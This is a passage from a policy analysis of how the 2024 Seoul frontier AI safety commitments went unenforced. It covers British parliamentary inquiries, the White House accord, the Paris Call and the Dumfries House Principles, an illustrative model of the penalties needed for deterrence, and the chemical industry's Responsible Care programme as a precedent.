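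*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, found British law on AI "patchy and confused", with many regulators dealing with some of the harms but no single body coordinating them. The committee also objected that powerful developers could pass liability on to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems, even though these users are often less able to spot the risks. The committee called for a new law and an oversight body "with teeth" covering the whole AI supply chain, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

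This would not necessarily have enforced the Seoul commitments, which concern severe risks from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons. The committee's examples were sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, unfair discipline at work and facial recognition in public places. A law that dealt well with those harms could still leave AISI without early access to a frontier model.

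Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a very different bill the same month, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. According to Jones, the bill would outlaw building superintelligent AI in Britain and require ministers to watch for and limit systems that might lead to it. It was a private member's bill, and few of those become law without government support.

Narayan responded to the pressure by arguing that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that Narayan argued at the Labour conference that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Narayan would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

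John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said that Narayan was overstating the legal position. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material in Britain may face a civil claim from the owners, but that is different from a prohibition. Narayan's argument also did not cover most of the problem, because none of the Seoul signatories has its headquarters in Britain and the disputes have been about models used in Britain, wherever they were trained.

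### The committee's ten gaps

Byrne's committee opened an inquiry on 13 October 2026. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees described the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and the committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). AISI and senior officials appeared last.

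The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth*, five weeks later. It praised AISI's expertise but concluded that the institute is "not a regulator" and that its work has depended on voluntary cooperation. In the committee's view, such cooperation cannot guarantee that AISI sees a model before release, that it hears about an incident, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

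The table compares the ten gaps the committee found in British policy with the nearest promises in the Seoul text.

| Gap in British policy | Nearest Seoul promise |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Each company sets its own thresholds |
| Statutory powers for model access | None, though companies consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Companies explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part |
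| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Companies assess risks during training "as appropriate" and secure unreleased weights |
| Safety evidence before release | Companies assess models before deployment, with no date for publishing results |
| Mandatory incident reporting | A general promise to share information |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Companies halt in extreme cases, which they identify themselves |
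| Safeguards for irreversible release | Nothing specific |
| Liability and redress | None |
| Protection for whistleblowers | None |

The committee disagreed with the Seoul approach most sharply over who decides which risks are intolerable. The commitments leave that decision to each company, but the committee wrote that decisions about the risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". If Parliament accepted that principle, a company could no longer defend a release simply by showing that it had stayed within limits it had set itself.

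The eighth gap concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can withdraw a chatbot from its own servers but cannot recall downloaded copies of a model. The committee noted that Chinese developers are producing more open-weight models, and that these models are difficult to control once released.

The committee doubted that any one measure would be enough. It suggested combining specific legislation for known risks with a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. Drawing on OECD estimates, it calculated that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, but argued that the country would get the full benefit only if people trusted the technology. It considered safety rules necessary for growth, although ministers often treat them as an obstacle.

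Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to the governing party, so its criticism was more than routine opposition. But the government can reject the committee's recommendations, and companies can refuse its requests.

METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic redacted part of the public version. On 27 November Byrne asked for the full text. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company on 4 December that the omitted information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. Anthropic accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work.

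Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for withholding the material from the public, but not from his committee, and asked to receive it in confidence by 11 December. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Anthropic's reason for not publishing the material is plausible, but it is a weaker reason for not letting MPs read it privately. The Seoul text gives Byrne little support on this point because it lets each company judge which "trusted actors" should see sensitive information. Commons committees have a formal power to send for papers but few practical means of enforcing it, especially against a company in California.

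### Whether a law would cost Britain access

On 6 December, 18 days after the committee's report, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. He warned on the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it legislated (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He thought that no single country could pass such a law on its own, and that proposing rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules.

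Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he thought this limited what British legislation could achieve. The committee had already conceded much of this, writing that most of the leading developers were beyond the UK's jurisdiction. If a company withheld its newest models from Britain rather than submit them to a compulsory test, British hospitals, banks and software firms would have to use older models than their foreign competitors did. Meta made a similar choice in 2024, when it withheld its multimodal Llama models from the European Union and blamed unpredictable regulation.

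Constantin, citing a report in *The Guardian*, writes that officials had a narrower fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. A developer may speak more freely to researchers than to a body that can fine it or block a sale. Because AISI has no legal right to access, it could lose that openness before a new law gave it any power.

Reynolds also said that Britain already relies on sector-based oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). Under this system, existing regulators supervise the use of AI in their own fields, such as finance or medicine. This suits harms that arise in one industry, but it does much less about a general-purpose model that can help with hacking, because no sector regulator is responsible for the model itself.

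Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Regulators routinely do this with other imports. A foreign drug company, for example, needs British approval to sell a medicine in the country, even though Parliament has no authority over its laboratories. A similar law for AI would require companies to provide safety evidence or undergo a test by AISI before selling to British customers, and each company would then decide whether the sales justified complying. Reynolds's remark about having nobody to regulate is too strong, because these companies have British customers and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

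Byrne's approach would not cover models that a company uses only inside its own offices in California, and it would do little about open-weight models that people download from abroad. Britain also has less bargaining power than the European Union because its market is much smaller.

Two events in 2026 cast doubt on the idea that Britain protects its access to frontier models by avoiding legislation, since it had no frontier AI law at the time of either. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, in June the United States temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which essentially barred foreign users from both. In September, Anthropic reportedly did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1.

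Reynolds could fairly reply that the relationship's fragility is a reason not to strain it further. A testing law might also make it awkward for companies to satisfy both governments. If Britain required AISI to test a model before sale, and the White House insisted on reviewing it first, a company could comply with both by launching later in Britain. The law therefore seems more likely to delay models in Britain than to keep them out permanently, although even a few months could matter to firms defending themselves against AI-assisted hacking.

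The objection also applies to only some of the committee's ten gaps. Compulsory access, a requirement for evidence before release and a power to halt deployment could all give a company a reason to avoid Britain. Whistleblower protections and a duty to report serious incidents would give it very little reason to do so. The government could legislate on those two without settling the argument about testing.

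Reynolds spoke at the end of a week in which the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for testing before release to become the norm. Burnham was also seeking an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, and King Charles had hosted the summit that produced the Dumfries House Principles. The government's position is consistent if it wants testing to become an international norm before it becomes British law. But Britain had already helped secure an international promise at Seoul, and when MPs asked whether a company had kept it, the government did not answer. The fear of losing access may also help explain that silence, since a government that relies on a developer's goodwill to see its models has a reason not to accuse it of breaking a promise.

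## What later summits and accords did about earlier promises

British ministers would not say which companies had kept the Seoul commitments. The French and Indian governments also had occasion to ask, as hosts of the Paris summit, where the safety frameworks were due, and the New Delhi summit that followed. The official texts from those two summits mention the Seoul commitments in passing or not at all. In the last four months of 2026, leading developers backed three new sets of promises: an accord at the White House, a declaration in Paris and a list of principles launched at Buckingham Palace. Some of the newer terms are firmer, notably a promise to hire outside auditors by a fixed date, but they apply to hardly any of the companies that missed the Seoul deadline.

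### Paris and the framework deadline

The Paris summit of February 2025 was the obvious place to count how many companies had published frameworks. About 60 countries signed its closing statement, in which they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but they did not list which companies had published a framework and which had not. The best-known counts came from outside government, from METR and The Midas Project.

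Britain and the United States, two of the governments best placed to ask whether developers had kept their commitments, did not sign the summit's main statement. Britain had announced the Seoul commitments nine months earlier, and 11 of their 20 signatories are based in the United States.

Several companies finished their frameworks only days before the Paris summit opened, which left France no time to judge their quality. But France could have checked in an afternoon which companies had a framework. A likelier explanation for why it didn't report this is that the purpose of the summits had changed. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a trend, starting in Paris, of hosts using the summits to attract and show off investment. A host that wants AI companies to invest has little reason to publicize which ones are late.

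### New Delhi's lighter commitments

The frameworks were a year overdue when the New Delhi summit opened in February 2026. The Indian government announced a new set of voluntary promises by AI companies, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (some accounts omit "Impact"). Developers agreed to share anonymised information about how people use AI and to strengthen the testing of models in different languages and settings.

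Perrigo, reporting from the summit, found that the two commitments made "no overt mention" of earlier summits' attempts to coordinate government action on AI risks. IAPS called the commitments a retreat from Seoul. They contain nothing comparable to the Seoul promise to withhold a model that is too dangerous, so a developer could keep both and still release a model it knew to be dangerous.

The New Delhi and Seoul commitments overlap only on testing. Testing models in more languages has some value for safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. The stated purpose in New Delhi, though, was mostly to make AI work better for people whose languages developers have neglected. That is a worthwhile goal, and the Indian government had good reason to pursue it, but it does not follow up on what developers promised in Seoul.

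The New Delhi announcements did not cancel the older promises, so a company that made both sets is still party to both. But the governments' declaration there left out frontier AI, which the Bletchley and Seoul declarations had discussed. Executives speaking at the summit meanwhile predicted faster progress than before, which would soon make the Seoul promises much more important. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away, and Demis Hassabis thought artificial general intelligence could arrive within five years.

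The American position made a joint review even less likely. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, said in New Delhi. A review in which mostly foreign governments inspected mostly American companies would have looked a lot like what Kratsios was rejecting, and a host would have had to start it over US objections. Strictly speaking, it would not have been governance, because governments could compare what companies had promised with what they had published without giving any international body power over them.

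Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gave Perrigo a more general reason for the lack of action: frontier development is so concentrated in the United States, with a little in China, that other countries have no leverage to force a global conversation. This explains well why a summit cannot impose rules. It explains much less about why there was no stocktake, because counting published documents requires no leverage. IAPS noted in one sentence of its blog post on the summit that several signatories had yet to publish the frameworks they had pledged.

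### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit and is home to two signatories, Naver and Samsung Electronics. Samsung had not published its framework by December 2025, whether or not Korean officials pressed it to. As Samsung's home government, South Korea was in a stronger position to ask than Britain was with Google.

South Korea passed a law on AI, as Britain had planned to do before dropping the idea. Under its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must identify, assess and reduce risks across the model's life cycle, and report the results to the science ministry. These requirements include much of what is in paragraph I of the Seoul commitments, but they are compulsory.

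The Act otherwise overlaps little with the Seoul commitments. It does not require developers of these large models to publish a safety framework, name a level of risk they would refuse to accept, or hold back a model that reaches it. A company could therefore comply with the Act without having kept its Seoul promise. Samsung's models probably fall below the computing threshold. Much of the Act deals with other subjects, such as labelling AI-generated content and the use of AI in high-stakes decisions. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government said it would wait at least a year before imposing any. That amount is trivial for the largest developers, so any effect will have to come from the legal duty itself and the ministry's power to order corrections.

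### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six Seoul signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) gives the agreement's formal name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Other names for it include the "Super Intelligence Accord" (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Some reports list SpaceX instead of xAI, because xAI is now part of SpaceX.

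Mark Zuckerberg reportedly proposed the accord at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). One of the companies making the promises therefore wrote them, which may be why they leave so much open. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

In the accord, the companies agreed to set up internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the responsible staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also agreed to have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and to form a board committee to read the auditor's reports.

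Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies were already doing some of what the accord covers or had previously promised to do it. The Seoul commitments, for example, include external red-teaming and internal responsibility for safety. The accord's main addition is the outside auditor, which a company must have to keep its word. A company could keep its Seoul commitments without involving any outsiders, as long as it said so.

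The signatories also wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". But on the day of the signing, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development, and he called the accord "morally binding". The White House announced no means of enforcing it. When asked about oversight, Trump said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would be able to catch people who used the models for harm, which is a separate issue from whether companies keep commitments such as hiring an auditor.

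The accord also had no dates at first. It gained them on 3 December, after the six companies met with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

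The accord makes one important improvement on the Seoul text, which left nobody in charge of following up. The accord's task force met the companies within ten weeks and got dates from them. Kratsios attended that meeting, so his objection in New Delhi evidently did not cover an American official asking American companies for deadlines.

The dates are easier to meet than they sound. A company can hire an auditor by signing a contract on 31 December, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. According to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site Semafor, the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor had still not been fully defined. xAI's draft framework was on time but had no thresholds, and companies could meet these dates with similarly incomplete work.

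There are also no rules about who may act as an auditor or what an audit must cover. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a professional auditor argued that the accord needs such rules, partly to protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. This worry is familiar from other industries, where the least demanding auditor has an advantage if companies choose and pay their own auditors and no common standard applies. Londono was more favourable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He saw the accord as a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thought it left some questions unanswered.

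The public at least knows roughly what the accord contains. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the White House had agreed another voluntary framework with the industry, under which the government reviews frontier models, and had kept its contents private. Smaller developers were unhappy about this. The framework may improve safety, but campaigners cannot hold a company to terms they cannot read, whereas they can quote the Seoul commitments, even though those are vague.

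### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

On 9 November, six weeks after the White House accord, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call. It is unrelated to the 2025 Paris summit, except that Macron hosted both. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including Britain, and nine companies as signatories. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies, leaving out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and adding the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

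Unlike the New Delhi commitments, the Paris Call mentions Seoul by name. The version in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) credits the "Frontier Safety Commitments of the Seoul AI Summit", along with several other efforts, with laying the groundwork for cooperation, but does not discuss whether the companies kept those commitments. Mistral AI, one of the companies that signed the Call, had published no framework ten months after the Seoul deadline.

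Some of the new terms go further than the Seoul ones. The signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight, whereas at Seoul each company set its own limits. Developers also promise mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, when the Seoul duties are weaker. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, a subject the Seoul text does not cover.

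The effect of these terms depends on what governments do next. A promise to follow national standards requires little of a company where the national authorities have set none, and Trump continues to oppose federal legislation in the United States, where Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have their headquarters. The promise on outside testing is also heavily qualified. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, later in the same sentence, only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that currently gives outsiders no access could argue that continuing to give none is consistent with existing practices.

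In the shutdown promise, developers agree to have an off switch but don't say when they would use it. The Paris Call has no equivalent of the Seoul thresholds, which is one reason for the complaint, reported by Stanciuc, from the French AI safety group CeSIA that it lacks teeth. It also has no deadlines. The signatories have committed to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models, which could replace the companies' private limits with shared ones, but they have not yet written it.

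### The Dumfries House Principles

The last of the new pledges began in September 2026, when King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland to consider whether they could agree on a set of principles. After confidential talks, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises international discussions, published ten principles on 4 December. They call for AI that serves people and the environment, prudence at the frontier, and human accountability, among other things. Developers are to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

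It is unclear which companies have promised to follow the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), instead says that people from these companies and Amazon contributed to developing the principles, and The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) similarly reports that the guidelines were "developed with" them. The difference matters if someone later alleges a breach. Google could not deny having agreed to the Seoul commitments, but a company accused of breaking these principles could easily say that it only attended a discussion and welcomed the outcome.

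The foundation says its principles should help people judge their choices and ask the right questions, not prescribe a regulatory system, so it would be unfair to judge them as a weak regulation. But they leave a gap, which Sir John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, identified in his otherwise warm statement for the launch. He said engineers would still have to turn the principles into practice, which includes being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

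The table compares the three pledges.

| | White House accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 4 December 2026 |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia (Stanciuc adds Sakana AI) | Sources disagree on whether Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed or only contributed |
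| Outside checks | An external auditor for each company | Independent evaluation "as appropriate" | None announced |
| Deadlines | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, added in December | None | None announced |
| Stated consequence of a breach | None announced | None | None announced |
| Reference to earlier pledges | None in press accounts | Names the Seoul commitments as groundwork | None in the launch announcement |

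### Replacement or gradual tightening

A sceptic would say that companies and governments replace old promises with new ones to avoid answering for the old ones, and that each signing gives the companies good publicity and the host an achievement while discussion moves on to the latest text. The White House accord partly fits this description. xAI had missed deadlines and Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause, but both signed on the same terms as everyone else, and the published accounts of the accord don't mention anyone questioning their records.

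The more hopeful reading is that voluntary promises become firmer with each round. On this view, the Seoul commitments established that developers should have safety frameworks, the White House accord adds auditors and dates, and legislation may follow once companies have shown that the steps are practical. Zuckerberg took this view after the White House meeting, telling reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. The best evidence for this reading is the December deadlines, because they came quickly, were negotiated by an official body, and turned a general promise into five specific ones.

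But the promises that have become firmer are about procedure. Companies have now promised more about who will check them and less about what they will refuse to do. Neither the Paris Call nor the four steps of the White House accord repeats the Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks a company cannot control. That promise is still formally in force, but its omission from the later texts could help a company that wanted people to forget it.

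The new pledges also have a narrower reach. Eleven of the 20 Seoul signatories, including all three Chinese companies, signed neither the accord nor the Paris Call. Of the eight companies that had published no framework by December 2025, only Mistral signed either one. Any gradual tightening is therefore limited to the companies that were already doing the most. For the rest, Seoul remains the main international promise, and in the texts described here, no later host addresses whether they kept it.

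Both readings can be true, since a government can obtain better terms while ignoring what happened to the earlier ones. But this is risky, because a company deciding how seriously to take the 31 December deadline will remember that no company lost its place among the signatories for missing the February 2025 deadline. According to LaCasse, nobody knows what repercussions, if any, will follow from missing the new dates. The task force could begin to change that in January by publishing which companies have hired an auditor and which have not.

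## Why a voluntary pledge has no enforcement

To enforce a promise, someone has to establish what it required, find that a company broke it, and penalise the company. The wording of the Seoul commitments makes the first step hard, and the text gives nobody the job of judging a company or the power to penalise it. Governments could have done this themselves, but the summit hosts had little power over most of the companies, and the United States, where 11 of the 20 signatories have their headquarters, had little desire to police them.

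### Hard and soft law

Political scientists grade international agreements on three scales. Obligation is how far the law binds the parties, precision is how exactly the text defines the required conduct, and delegation is how much power the parties give an outsider, such as a court, to interpret the rules and settle disputes. Hard law scores high on all three. Soft law falls short on at least one, so the term covers anything from a binding treaty with vague clauses to a statement of good intentions. The scheme describes agreements between states, so it applies to companies' promises only by analogy.

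The Seoul commitments impose little obligation, since the companies call them "voluntary" in the opening section of AGORA's copy. They also give no outside body authority to interpret or enforce them. Some of the commitments are more precise than others, and the deadline for safety frameworks was exact.

The exact date made a missed deadline easy to spot, but it gave the eight companies without a framework no new reason to publish one.

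States choose soft law for good reasons. They can agree on it sooner, give up less sovereignty, and commit themselves before they know enough to write exact rules. The last reason was strong at Seoul, because nobody had settled which tests show that a model is dangerous. But states also weaken their own promises this way. Guzman, a legal scholar, finds it puzzling that they so often leave out monitoring and dispute resolution, when international law already provides few ways to enforce a commitment. *International Soft Law*, by Guzman and Meyer, reports that scholars disagree about why states use soft law and even about whether it is a coherent category. Gaps like those in the Seoul text are common in agreements of this kind, so they are poor evidence that anyone intended the promises to fail.

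### Vague wording, no judge and no penalty

Vague wording protects a company even when most people would think it had broken its word. A critic must first win an argument about what "deploying" or "as appropriate" means, and the company can always offer another reading. Wang and colleagues found the same problem in the White House commitments, which often left unclear what a company had to do to keep a promise.

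Nobody can issue a binding interpretation of the Seoul commitments, so each dispute over their vague wording starts without a precedent. In court, a judge would choose one reading, and the parties to later cases would know which reading applied. Nobody formally accepted or rejected Google's claim that an "experimental" release did not yet need a model card, and another company could make the same claim. Journalists and campaigners can publish their own verdicts, but a company can disregard an unfavorable verdict and wait for a better one.

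The host government would not have needed a new law to impose the mildest penalty, removing a company from the list of signatories. However, removal would release the company from its promise. It would also shorten the list, which a government that presented the number of signatories as an achievement has an obvious reason to avoid.

The companies also can't easily punish each other. Competition law often restricts the penalties that members of an industry may impose for breaking a collective agreement, because rivals could use them to fix prices or shut out a competitor. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, notes that the White House eased a related worry in 2023 by endorsing the exchange of safety information between companies. However, fining a rival goes much further than sharing information.

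### Hosts without continuity or leverage

Each summit has had a new host. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, point out that the series has no secretariat, no coordinating body and no system for tracking whether promises from the previous meeting are kept. Switzerland was confirmed as the 2027 host only at New Delhi. A French official who pressed Samsung for its framework in February 2025 would have been asking it to keep a promise made to Britain and South Korea. France would have taken on the diplomatic friction for a benefit shared by every country.

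Hosts also want investment from the companies, and some governments depend on developers for early access to their models, which explains the British fear of losing it. It is hard to prove that a government kept quiet for either reason, since silence leaves no record. But the incentive to keep quiet is clear, and it grows as the models become more important.

Even a determined host government would have limited jurisdiction over companies based abroad. Andrew King, a management scholar, wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that nations "have little control over the behavior of firms in distant locations". Only three of the 20 signatories were based in the four countries that hosted or co-hosted summits up to New Delhi: Naver and Samsung in South Korea, and Mistral in France. Distance cannot be the whole explanation for missed commitments,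 because Samsung and Mistral were among the eight companies with no framework by December 2025.

### What it would cost to deter an early release

Competition gives a company a reason to break even a promise its managers believe in. A developer that delays a release to finish its safety report loses sales to one that doesn't, but the report helps protect public trust in AI companies, which benefits them all. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, identified this as a general problem with self-regulation, since the whole industry often suffers when it fails and each company is therefore tempted to leave the effort to others.

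This example uses invented figures to show how large a penalty would have to be to deter a company from breaking its pledge. Suppose a company finishes a model three weeks before its safety report and gains $10 million for each week of earlier release, so it gains $30 million by releasing at once. Outsiders notice the missing report with a probability of 0.9. If they notice, whoever can impose a penalty judges the lapse a breach with a probability of only 0.3, because the pledge's wording is vague. The chance that the company pays is therefore 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. A penalty deters the company only if 0.27 times its size exceeds $30 million, so it must be more than 30 ÷ 0.27, or about $111 million.

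The table changes the two probabilities and leaves the gain at $30 million.

| Invented scenario | Chance of notice | Chance that a noticed lapse counts as a breach | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague wording, outsiders watching | 0.9 | 0.3 | $111 million |
| Clear definition of deployment and a fixed date for reports | 0.9 | 0.8 | $42 million |
| Official adjudicator who examines every release, vague wording | 1.0 | 0.5 | $60 million |
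| Clear wording and an official adjudicator | 1.0 | 0.95 | $32 million |
| Unfinished safety tests, vague wording, outsiders watching | 0.1 | 0.3 | $1 billion |

In this example, a clearer definition helps more than an adjudicator because outsiders already notice most missing reports. An adjudicator would help more with unfinished tests, which outsiders rarely discover. An inspector with access to the test records could raise the chance of detection from 0.1 to 0.9, which would cut the necessary penalty from $1 billion to $111 million with no change to the text.

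Neither improvement can bring the required penalty below $30 million, because even a certain penalty has to exceed the gain. Neither has any deterrent effect if the penalty is zero, as it is under the Seoul text. A small fine would hardly differ from none, because a fine of $20,000, roughly the maximum under South Korea's AI Basic Act, would offset only about 20 minutes of early sales even if it were certain to be imposed.

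The model leaves out several things that make real companies easier to deter. The company's own staff know about a lapse whether or not outsiders notice. If an early release cost the company $10 million in resignations and lost morale, its gain would fall to $20 million and the necessary penalty to $74 million. A company can also hire more people to finish the report on time. If that cost $2 million, a penalty of about $7.4 million would be enough to make hiring them cheaper. A fairly small penalty should therefore prevent late paperwork. Preventing a breach of the promise to withhold a dangerous model would take a much larger one, because keeping that promise means giving up the sales altogether.

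Repeated dealings with a government can strengthen or weaken a company's incentive to keep its pledge. A company that wants government contracts next year has more to lose than a single fine, but the government has a reason to forgive a breach if it wants access to the company's next model. Releasing a model first may also be worth more than three weeks of sales if the customers stay.

The most important omission is that a company can refuse to sign. A company that intends to keep its promise might still think there is a 5% chance that someone will wrongly judge it in breach. With a $111 million penalty, signing would cost it about $5.6 million on average, which may be more than the good publicity is worth. This is a strong reason to clarify the pledge's wording before raising the penalty.

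### The chemical industry's experiment

The American chemical industry provides the best-known test of whether shame and shared standards can replace penalties. In December 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The public didn't distinguish between companies, so even careful ones suffered for the failures of others. In October 1989, the industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

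Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets, much as the Seoul signatories set their own thresholds. Members assessed themselves once a year and sent in the result, signed by the chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox published their evaluation, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, in 2000. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist" in a trade magazine quoted in the paper.

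King and Lenox tracked 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using a federal register in which factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, then compared each factory's emissions with what they would expect from its size and line of business. Membership grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

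The companies that joined were larger and better known than the rest, and they polluted more for their size and sector. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and by most estimates more slowly. Before 1990 the two groups had been cutting emissions at similar rates. Non-members then sped up by about 11 percentage points a year, while members sped up by less than 2, which is hard to distinguish statistically from no change.

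King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. A company could join a voluntary program for the reputation and skip the work, and outsiders couldn't tell it apart from members that did the work. King and Lenox call this effect a "smoke screen". The list of Seoul signatories likewise doesn't distinguish the companies that published a framework from those that never did.

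The evidence that the programme made members worse is weaker. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant. Their models also accounted for only a small part of the variation in how fast companies improved. The gap may have arisen because members reported their early emissions more honestly or had fewer cheap improvements left to make. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and the programme may have helped by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it. Lenox later credited the general improvement mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

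Later estimates are worse for pollution and much better for accidents. An analysis that corrected for companies' choice to join estimated that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A different statistical method gave a benefit less than a quarter as large, though still worth $180 million a year across the industry.

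A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people, few of whom notice. If that is right, voluntary AI promises should work best where a failure would hurt the developer itself. They should therefore work better for securing model weights against theft than for reporting a model's dangers to the public on time and in full.

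After King and Lenox's work appeared, the industry added outside checks and a system for disciplining companies that fell short. King was optimistic about these reforms in a later account for Tuck School of Business, but two evaluations of the certification that became compulsory in 2005 found little support for his optimism. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and detected no effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities.

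These results are a warning for the White House accord, which relies on external auditors. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure even if the procedure doesn't make anything safer. According to King and Lenox, self-regulation was more successful in the nuclear power industry, but that industry's association could turn to a regulator. It twice gave its assessment of a company to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which once ordered a shutdown. The industry was also small, and regulation had limited competition. AI has few leading developers, but they compete fiercely, and most have no comparable regulator.

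### The threat of a law

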